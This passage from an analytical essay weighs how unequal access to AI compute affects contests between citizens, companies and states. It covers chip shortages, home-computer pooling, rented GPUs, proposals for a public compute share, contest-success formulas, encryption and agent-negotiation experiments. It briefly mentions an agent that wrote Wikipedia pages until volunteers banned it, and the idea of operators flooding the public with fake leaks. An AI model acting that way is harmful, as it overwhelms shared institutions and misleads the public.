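All this fits Heim's argument, but demand also exceeded supply in the United States, where the cost of renting AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. The amount of AI that Chinese companies run is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold shortage. Doubao alone was processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June, while Google, which owns about five times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined, reported about 105 trillion in May.

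Smaller models and Chinese developers' work on efficiency probably explain much of the difference. Chan lists models that use only a few of their weights for each token, heavier compression, and ways of handling long texts with less compute. So the shortage seems to limit wide use of the largest models, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, much more than wide use of AI overall.

### Does it matter whose chips run the model?

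Chan told the committee that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to human-level AI mattered, but that China is also competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into robots and other machines. Chinese developers give away many of their best models, and Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Anthropic concedes that cheap models and faster adoption could bring China advantages that outweigh the disadvantage of less capable AI.

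The best public evidence on adoption comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 48 per cent of OpenRouter's requests in one week of October, compared with 40 per cent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined. DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

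By late November some headlines put Chinese usage at twelve times American usage. That figure, in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026), compares only the nine most-used models, which processed 166 trillion Chinese tokens and 14 trillion American ones. OpenRouter's total for the week was 252 trillion. If all the remaining 72 trillion went through American models, the ratio would be about 2 to 1. A single week is also weak evidence, because the Chinese figure was only 111 trillion the week before, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). And OpenRouter is a small part of the market. Its total comes to 36 trillion tokens a day, about a third of Google's daily total in May.

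Much of this usage doesn't need Chinese chips. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* notes that more than 40 providers offer DeepSeek's most popular model on OpenRouter. The model's weights are public, so any company with chips can run it and keep the revenue. DeepSeek could therefore lead on OpenRouter in the same week it began turning away free users of its own chatbot.

Heim's argument is weaker for open-weight models, because a country can spread a model more widely than its own chips would allow. But it still holds for the services China can sell directly and for work that a government won't put on foreign machines.

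### When a tenant loses the chips

China is an imperfect test of what developers can do with less compute, because its developers were never limited to the chips inside China. Many rented American chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed.

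Moonshot is badly exposed because it prefers to rent compute overseas. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of the company who says that losing all foreign compute would stretch the time between its major models from six months to a year or more. Its next model might not arrive until mid-2027. Capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Zhipu's next flagship is late too, partly because American companies have become better at stopping *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

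So a severe enough chip shortage can delay even one good model. Heim's distinction applies only to a country that has enough compute for its flagship model but too little for everything else. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

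The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the founder of a Chinese education-technology firm told AFP the restrictions had minimal effect on application builders, because few of them train their own models. These companies already have models good enough for their products and can keep running them.

### Pooling home computers

Home computers are the only large stock of computing power that ordinary people own. The best precedent for pooling them is Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' machines. More than a million people took part during the COVID-19 pandemic, Maxwell Zimmerman and colleagues wrote in *Nature Chemistry* in 2021. In April 2020 the project reported a peak of about 2.4 exaflops (2.4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second), more than the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers combined.

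An H100 does about 67 trillion operations a second at the 32-bit precision common in such simulations, so Folding@home's peak was equal to about 36,000 H100s. OpenAI was using nearly 50 times as many at the end of 2025.

Home machines have improved since. A mid-range gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4060 can do about 120 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 6 per cent as many as an H100. If 100 million homes had one (a guess at the order of magnitude), together they would match the 6.1 million H100-equivalents of the five leading developers. But if a million people joined, as in 2020, and each lent a card for eight hours a day, the pool would average about 20,000 H100-equivalents.

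Raw speed is also the easiest requirement to meet. An RTX 4060 has 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek V3 needs about 335 gigabytes even when compressed, so the model would have to be split across at least 42 cards.

A model computes each token in stages, so every token would have to pass through all 42 homes in order. If each handover took 30 milliseconds, generating one token would take 1.3 seconds and writing a 400-word page about 11 minutes. Reading would be slow because of the amount of data sent between homes. Each home would send the next about 14 kilobytes per token, or about 230 megabytes for the 30-page contract from earlier. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, each handover of the contract would take a minute and a half.

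People also switch their computers off. If each machine is available 99 per cent of the time, all 42 are available together 66 per cent of the time, and if each is available 90 per cent of the time, that falls to about 1 per cent. A network can keep spare copies of every part, but then it needs several times as many machines.

Users also have to trust the strangers whose computers run parts of the model. A stranger might read the user's documents, substitute a cheaper model or send back nonsense. Folding@home had less of this problem because it could send the same simulation to someone else if a result looked wrong, and its protein simulations contained no private user data.

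The results so far reflect these problems. Petals, a research system introduced in 2022, splits a model across volunteers' machines. Its developers reported about one token a second from the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model, and later up to six from the smaller Llama 2. They advise people with sensitive data to set up a private network with people they trust.

In 2025 Prime Intellect used outside contributors' machines to generate practice answers while it trained a 32-billion-parameter model. It also published a method that uses a compact record of the model's internal calculations to check that a contributor had run the right model. The method addresses cheating but not privacy. Prime Intellect sells computing and profits if people believe in such networks, so its claims need independent tests.

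Pooling works much better when each home runs a whole small model on its own tasks, because the machines then hardly need to communicate. A million volunteers could transcribe an archive this way. If each volunteer's card ran an 8-billion-parameter model at 40 tokens a second for eight hours a day, together they would produce 1.15 trillion tokens a day, about as many as one of Google's largest business customers uses.

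Pooling home computers would not necessarily save money. At 10 cents per million tokens, each volunteer's daily output would be worth about 12 cents. A computer drawing 150 watts for those eight hours uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours, which cost 18 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running several tasks at once would improve these figures, but volunteers might still do better to switch off their computers and donate the money saved on electricity. The stronger reason to pool home computers is that no provider can cut them off.

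### Renting by the hour

Someone who owns no chips can rent a large number of them briefly. Renting an H100 for a year cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Prices have risen this year, so $3 an hour is a reasonable guess for the current rate.

The earlier estimate of OpenAI's output implies about 40 million tokens a day per H100-equivalent, enough for nine instances each writing 50 tokens a second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would run about 90,000 instances and cost $720,000 a day. A large charity could afford one such day, for example to answer a public consultation before it closes, if it could find a provider with 10,000 chips available. The 750 H100s that the American rule allows would run about 7,000 instances.

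For everyday use, buying tokens is usually cheaper than renting chips. Eight H100s, which would cost $24 an hour to rent, have enough memory for DeepSeek V3 if it is compressed to 4 bits per parameter. One person running a single instance would pay the whole $24, while a group that kept about 70 instances busy would pay around 34 cents an hour for each. An hour of output from one instance at the same speed is 180,000 tokens, which cost $1.80 from GPT-6.2 Sol or about 12 cents from DeepSeek's cheapest popular model. Providers can charge so little because many customers share the chips. Renting chips makes sense for a group with steady work, or for someone who doesn't want a model provider to see their documents.

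### A public share

Governments already give computing time to some people, mostly scientists. Chan describes American support as fragmented and wants a larger programme for university researchers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips roughly equal to H100s. It is useful to a few hundred research teams, but if it were divided among the country's 69 million people, each would get one instance for about a minute a day.

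Some people have proposed giving everyone a share. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a "universal basic compute", in which each person would receive a slice of a future model's computing capacity and could use it, sell it or donate it. His company would be an obvious supplier. The size of the slice depends on what a government divides up:

| Capacity divided equally | Tokens per person per day | One instance could run for |
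|---|---|---|
| All working AI chips, among everyone in the world | 77,000 | 26 minutes a day |
| The five largest American owners' chips, among Americans | 1.3 million | 7.5 hours a day |
| A tenth of those chips, among Americans | 130,000 | 45 minutes a day |
| Isambard-AI, among people in Britain | 3,100 | 1 minute a day |

These figures assume 16 million working H100-equivalents and a model of GPT-5's estimated size. A model with 10 billion active parameters would run 5 to 30 times as long on the same share. Nobody has proposed confiscating every chip, and the scenarios in the first two rows would leave no compute for training new models or for businesses.

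Even 26 minutes is enough for most of the personal tasks described earlier, such as reading a contract or drafting an appeal. A personal employee would need more, because a day of agent work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, giving every American one agent for each working day would cost $660 billion to $6.6 trillion a year. It would also take 7 to 67 million H100-equivalents, when the whole world had about 16 million. With GPT-6 Luna, at 50 cents per million tokens, the cost would fall to $33 billion to $330 billion, but the assistant would be much weaker.

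Whether people can sell their compute allowance matters as much as its size. Most people would use only part of their allowance and could reasonably prefer the money, but the buyers would mostly be companies that already have a lot of compute. If people could donate their allowances but not sell them, a trade union with 100,000 members, each giving 26 minutes a day, could keep about 1,800 instances running around the clock.

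## Can broad access offset an advantage in the number of instances?

Giving everyone a good model doesn't change how many copies an opponent can run. Whether the model still helps depends largely on how much extra effort raises a side's chance of winning, and economists have a standard formula for this relationship.

### What a hundredfold disadvantage costs

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the formula for lobbying, in which rivals spend money to win a favour from the government. If one side puts in effort x and its opponent puts in y, the chance that x wins is

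x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The number m measures how strongly extra effort affects the outcome. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls it the "mass effect parameter". When m is close to zero, the result is almost a coin toss regardless of effort, while at very large m the side with slightly more effort nearly always wins. The race for the last concert ticket had m = 1, because every attempt had the same chance of succeeding.

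| m | Chance of winning with 1 instance against 100 | Instances needed for a 10% chance against 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | About 1 |
| 1 | 1% | 11 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 33 |

The rules of a contest partly determine m. It is lower when officials judge public comments by their arguments than when they count the comments. A court also lowers m by limiting each side to 20 pages, although a company's other 99 instances might still improve those pages. Rules like these help the weaker side without giving it more compute.

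The same formula can account for model quality if each side's effort is multiplied by its effectiveness. Suppose a company has a hundred times as many instances as a customer, and each is ten times as effective. At m = 1, the customer has about a 0.1 per cent chance of winning. Broad access to the same model raises that to about 1 per cent, because the company still has a hundred times as many instances.

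Tullock's formula is harsh on anyone who stays out, since a side that does nothing loses everything to an opponent that does anything at all. Hirshleifer offers an alternative in which the result depends on the difference between the two efforts:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

In the difference version, k plays the role of m, and a side that makes no effort can still keep part of the prize. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the stronger side values the prize four times as highly, and the weaker side spends nothing but still keeps about 7 per cent. He thinks Tullock's version suits a fight on open ground with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference version suits conflicts with places to hide, imperfect information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. AI agents don't get tired and are good at searching, so they may make some conflicts fit Tullock's version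 better.

The difference version isn't always better for the weaker side, though. With k = 0.04, one instance against 100 has about a 2 per cent chance of winning. If cheaper inference lets both sides run ten times as many instances, the weaker side's chance falls to practically zero.

### How much will the stronger side use?

These calculations assume that the stronger side uses everything it has, which is often a bad idea. In the dispute over a £300 deposit, with m = 1, each side's expected gain is £300 times its chance of winning, minus what it spends. If landlord and tenant both maximise this gain, each spends £75, however rich the landlord is, so a tenant who can afford £75 has an even chance of winning.

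The tenant does worse if the landlord cares more about winning. A landlord with many tenants might fear that one defeat will encourage the others, and so value a win at £3,000. The landlord would then spend about £248 and the tenant about £25, and the tenant's chance of winning would fall to 9 per cent.

Powerful actors usually have other uses for their resources. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer or smaller sides often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. The richer side gains ground only when the conflict is decisive enough (a high m in Tullock's formula).

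In a simple version of the argument, one side has 1 unit of compute and the other has 100. Each divides its compute between useful work and fighting, and they fight over everything the work produces. At m = 1, the poorer side does best by putting its whole unit into fighting, and the richer side by putting about 9 units into fighting and 91 into work. The poorer side ends up with about 10 per cent of the output, though it started with 1 per cent of the compute. At m = 2 it gets 3 per cent. At m = 4 it gets slightly less than 1 per cent, so the paradox disappears.

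This is probably a fair description of many companies. An AI provider earns money by serving customers, so every instance it uses against a critic costs it revenue. The description is a poor fit for a ruler who fears losing office and would give up almost any other use of the chips to keep it. Even when the paradox holds, the weaker side has to put all its resources into the fight, leaving none for other work.

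Powerful actors also tend to face many people at once. A retailer with a million agents and a million customers has one agent per customer, so a customer with one good agent isn't outnumbered. But an actor that can choose its targets doesn't have to spread its agents evenly. A government with a million agents could assign a thousand to each of a thousand critics. Broad access therefore protects a typical customer much better than someone a powerful actor has singled out, unless other people use their agents to help that person.

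### When defence overtakes attack

Some defensive jobs can be finished, and then the opponent's numbers stop mattering. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of software security, a program has N unknown flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, in proportion to its effort, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

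A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, where neither A nor D can be larger than N. For a program with 1,000 flaws, that gives:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, attacker with equal effort | Usable flaws, attacker with 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 900 |
| 500 | 250 | 500 |
| 900 | 90 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides put in equal effort, increasing that effort helps the attacker at first, because the two rarely find the same flaws. Further increases help the defender, who by then has found nearly everything. The last column shows that if a defender with few instances can finish the search, even an attacker with a hundred times the effort finds no flaws the defender missed.

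The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that owners fix every flaw they find, though real patching is much slower. But Garfinkel and Dafoe think that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would favour the defender. Broad access to the same few AI models might have that effect.

They set out conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern. A fully protected point must stop any attack made there, and it must be possible to protect every point with a large enough investment. Until the defender has invested that much, the attacker must be able to exploit weakly covered points. An attack must also count as a success if it gets through at any point and as a failure otherwise.

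A ship's missile defence probably can't meet the requirement to cover every point, because the defensive missiles would get in one another's way long before there were enough of them. If the ship fires two at each incoming missile, and each has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, about a quarter get through, which is 2 or 3 out of 10 but 250 out of 1,000. Similarly, a filter that stops 99 per cent of scam messages lets through 1 of every 100 sent but 100 of every 10,000, so a fraudster with more instances reaches more victims even if everyone has the same filter.

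### Encryption

Encryption, which scrambles a message using a secret key, is the clearest case of a defence that takes little computation to use but an infeasible amount to break by trying every key. One version of AES, a standard encryption method, uses 128-bit keys, which gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys.

Suppose an attacker controlled all 16 million or so H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and each did a quadrillion operations a second and needed only one operation to test a key (it would need many more). Trying every key would take about 670 million years. With a hundred times as many chips, it would still take 6.7 million years. A phone needs well under a thousandth of a second to encrypt everything its owner writes in a day, and each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work while adding almost nothing to the phone's.

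Encryption doesn't protect a message that the opponent can get without breaking the key. Police can seize an unlocked phone, and a company that holds its customers' keys can hand them over. An intelligence agency can exploit a flaw in the phone's software, and having many instances does help with that. Encryption also doesn't usually hide who is talking to whom, and it can't stop a street camera from recording someone's face. Citizens therefore have hardly any technical defence against Patel's hundred million cameras, even though they can strongly protect their private messages in transit.

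### Checking what an opponent produces

A side with few instances can also rely on results that are hard to produce but easy to check. In 2020 researchers found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, using about 2,700 years of processor time. Anyone can confirm the answer almost instantly on a laptop by multiplying the factors together. Proofs written in Lean are also easier to check than to find. GPT-6 Astra's attempts on the Erdős problems cost more than $220,000, but someone who couldn't pay for that search can check a finished proof on an ordinary computer.

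In a dispute, the advantage depends on how many fewer resources it takes to check a claim than to produce one. A side with 1/R of its opponent's resources can check everything its opponent claims only if checking a claim takes at most 1/R of the resources needed to produce it. If the opponent has a hundred times the resources, that limit is 1 per cent.

One instance of a model is enough to check some claims. If a company's lawyers cite 50 earlier court decisions, one instance can look up all 50 and see whether they exist and support the argument. But a lie can take far more work to refute than to produce. A model can invent a statistic in 30 tokens, and refuting it may require reading 10,000 tokens, over 300 times as many. A person with one instance then falls behind even an opponent who also has only one. Institutions can restore the balance by requiring whoever states a fact to prove it,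 or by limiting how many claims each side may submit. If a social media platform does neither, its readers have to do most of the checking.

### One disclosure can be enough

A journalist may need only one trace of a secret to expose it, so someone keeping the secret has to hide every trace. If a scheme leaves 50 independent traces and a search has a 5 per cent chance of spotting each, the chance of finding at least one is 92 per cent. Publication then follows the best-shot rule, because one good disclosure informs everyone.

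In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* points out that the agency had run the programme for years with the approval of a secret court. Congress passed a law ending the programme in 2015. No amount of computing would easily have let outsiders do what Snowden did, though he also needed newspapers to publish the documents and a legislature to change the law.

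Disclosure fails when people don't believe it or can't act on it. An opponent with many instances could publish hundreds of convincing fake leaks, making a real one look like another fake. Replacing staff with loyal AI agents would also remove the people most likely to come forward. A citizen's model can search only records that are public or have been leaked.

### Acting together

When the result depends on the sum of separate efforts, many people with one instance each can match one large opponent, without the technical trouble of pooling home computers. But they first have to find one another and agree on a goal.

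Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to help people find others with the same grievance, compare the standard terms in their contracts, and coordinate complaints or a move to a competitor. Suppose a phone company has overcharged 10,000 customers by £20 each. Most wouldn't notice, and few would go to court over £20. Agents that compared their users' bills could find the overcharge and combine the customers' claims into one for £200,000, which a lawyer might take. How many instances the customers run matters less here than their ability to discover that they have the same problem.

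This fails if each person leaves the work to others, or if the company buys off the organisers. It also fails if the opponent controls the place where the agents have to act. Pattison and colleagues describe online platforms that block or slow down their users' agents, often in secret. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on behalf of users. In July 2026, courts were still reviewing whether such an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from the user.

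The paper proposes that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent instead. Platforms would have to disclose any limits on agents and justify them by citing concrete harms. Under those rules, a company couldn't make its customers' agents useless simply by refusing to deal with them.

Platforms also have reasonable complaints. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia pages, and the site's volunteers later banned it. One agent like this is a small nuisance, but a few hundred could take up all the volunteers' time. When everybody has an agent, the agents may overwhelm shared institutions before they overwhelm any powerful opponent.

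### What happens when unequal agents negotiate

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents of different quality bargain on people's behalf. Pairs of agents negotiated over real electronics, vehicles and property for up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

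The baseline used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, as both buyer and seller. Weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and got 7 to 14 per cent less when selling to it, so the seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's.

Some weak agents made mistakes that harmed their users even without a clever opponent. Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a home computer, exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases. Other agents revealed a generous budget early on, and when the seller raised the price to match, they paid more than the retail price. All these models are old, and newer small ones may make fewer such mistakes.

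In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once in December 2025. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
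|---|---|
| Deals completed | About 2 more per person |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

The median item cost $12, so these are large differences. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Giving an agent a better model made a significant difference, but telling it to bargain aggressively did not.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic sells the better model and studied its own staff, so the exact prices may not carry over to other markets. The fairness ratings are more worrying, because customers who don't realise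 they have a poor agent won't ask for a better one.

Both experiments varied the quality of the agents and gave each person exactly one. They are good evidence that unequal model access costs people money, but neither measured the effect of running a hundred agents against one, so their results can't provide an estimate of m.

A rough calculation suggests that numbers help a shopper only up to a point. Suppose sellers' quotes for a product fall evenly between $80 and $120, and a buyer's agents collect n separate quotes. The lowest will be, on average,

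80 + 40 / (n + 1)

dollars. One agent gets an average price of $100, ten get about $84 and a hundred get about $80. Most of the saving comes from the first ten, which many people could afford. A seller might benefit more from scale, for example by rehearsing thousands of simulated negotiations before meeting a real customer, but that too needs testing.

Proposed remedies also mostly concern quality. Pattison and colleagues mention guaranteeing everyone a baseline service, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials could prevent the mismatch between Opus and Haiku, but they wouldn't stop a company from having a thousand equally good agents support the one that does the talking.

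### Can citizens keep up with governments and companies?

On a hopeful view, many of these encounters needn't be contests. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that agents could let large numbers of people reach agreements with little time or expense. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who held that people can settle conflicts over problems such as noise by bargaining, as long as bargaining takes little time or money.

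Suppose a bar earns an extra £1,000 a month by staying open late, and each of 500 neighbours loses sleep they value at £3. The neighbours lose £1,500 in total, so they could pay the bar £1,200 to close early and everyone would be better off. This won't happen if taking part uses £20 worth of each neighbour's time, but it might if an agent can do it for 10p. Even if the bar had a thousand instances of the model, the deal could still go ahead, because both sides gain from it.

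But the two sides have to divide the gain. Both could accept any payment between £1,000 and £1,500, and a better negotiator could win more of that £500. Some neighbours may refuse to pay and hope that the rest will. Who pays whom also depends on the law, since neighbours with a right to quiet could make the bar pay them. Krier's idea works best between parties who need each other's consent, and a government that can issue an order has less reason to bargain.

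Patel is pessimistic because he sees AI as giving everybody more leverage on the assets and authority they already have, and the government starts with a monopoly on violence. If AI multiplies both sides' power equally, the weaker side's chances don't improve.

But the multiplier may not be the same for everyone. A person who has never been able to afford a lawyer may gain far more from an agent than a company that already employs fifty. Patel's point is more convincing about authority than about assets. The police can still arrest someone whose agent writes an excellent objection. He puts his hope in laws against particular abuses, a public expectation that the government doesn't spy on everyone, and models with enough moral sense to refuse. He compares such models to the East German border guards who would not shoot in 1989.

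In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for deliberately speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples include privacy tools, secure software, protection against airborne disease, and systems that help people judge what they read. A small community that can protect itself with few resources has less need of a powerful protector who might turn on it. Encryption shows that defence can work even against an opponent who controls all the world's chips.

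Few other defences favour the defender as strongly as encryption does. Models that find software flaws also help attackers, and no comparable tool protects people from an employer or tax office that already holds their records. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepts that better defences may not arrive in time. As a last resort, he considers a way of cutting the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. His aim was to slow down dangerous AI, but a cut that fell on data centres and spared home computers would also shrink the largest actors' lead in instances.

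In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski calls for a shared research programme with very large computing resources, open to scientists outside the main AI companies. He concedes that it would have less money than the biggest laboratories, but argues that scarcity can push researchers towards ideas the laboratories overlook. That is plausible for discoveries, where one good result helps everyone who reads it, but this advantage wouldn't help much in a contest that the side with more instances usually wins.

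Bullock, Hammond and Krier question whether citizens should want to win every such contest. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and restrain each other. Advanced AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government might use it to watch and control people, or private groups might become so capable that the government could no longer enforce the law.

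Giving everyone a capable model reduces the danger that the state will overpower its citizens, but it may also leave the state too weak to serve them. The flood of new lawsuits is a mild example, since courts that can't keep up also fail people with good claims. Bullock and his co-authors recommend keeping human oversight alongside automated decisions and adapting the rules as the technology changes. Their argument doesn't establish how much compute a government should have, because the corridor doesn't translate into a ratio of instances. But it is a reason not to deny public institutions compute to make citizens relatively stronger. A tenant whose agent prepares a strong case still needs a court that can hear it and officials who can make the landlord pay.
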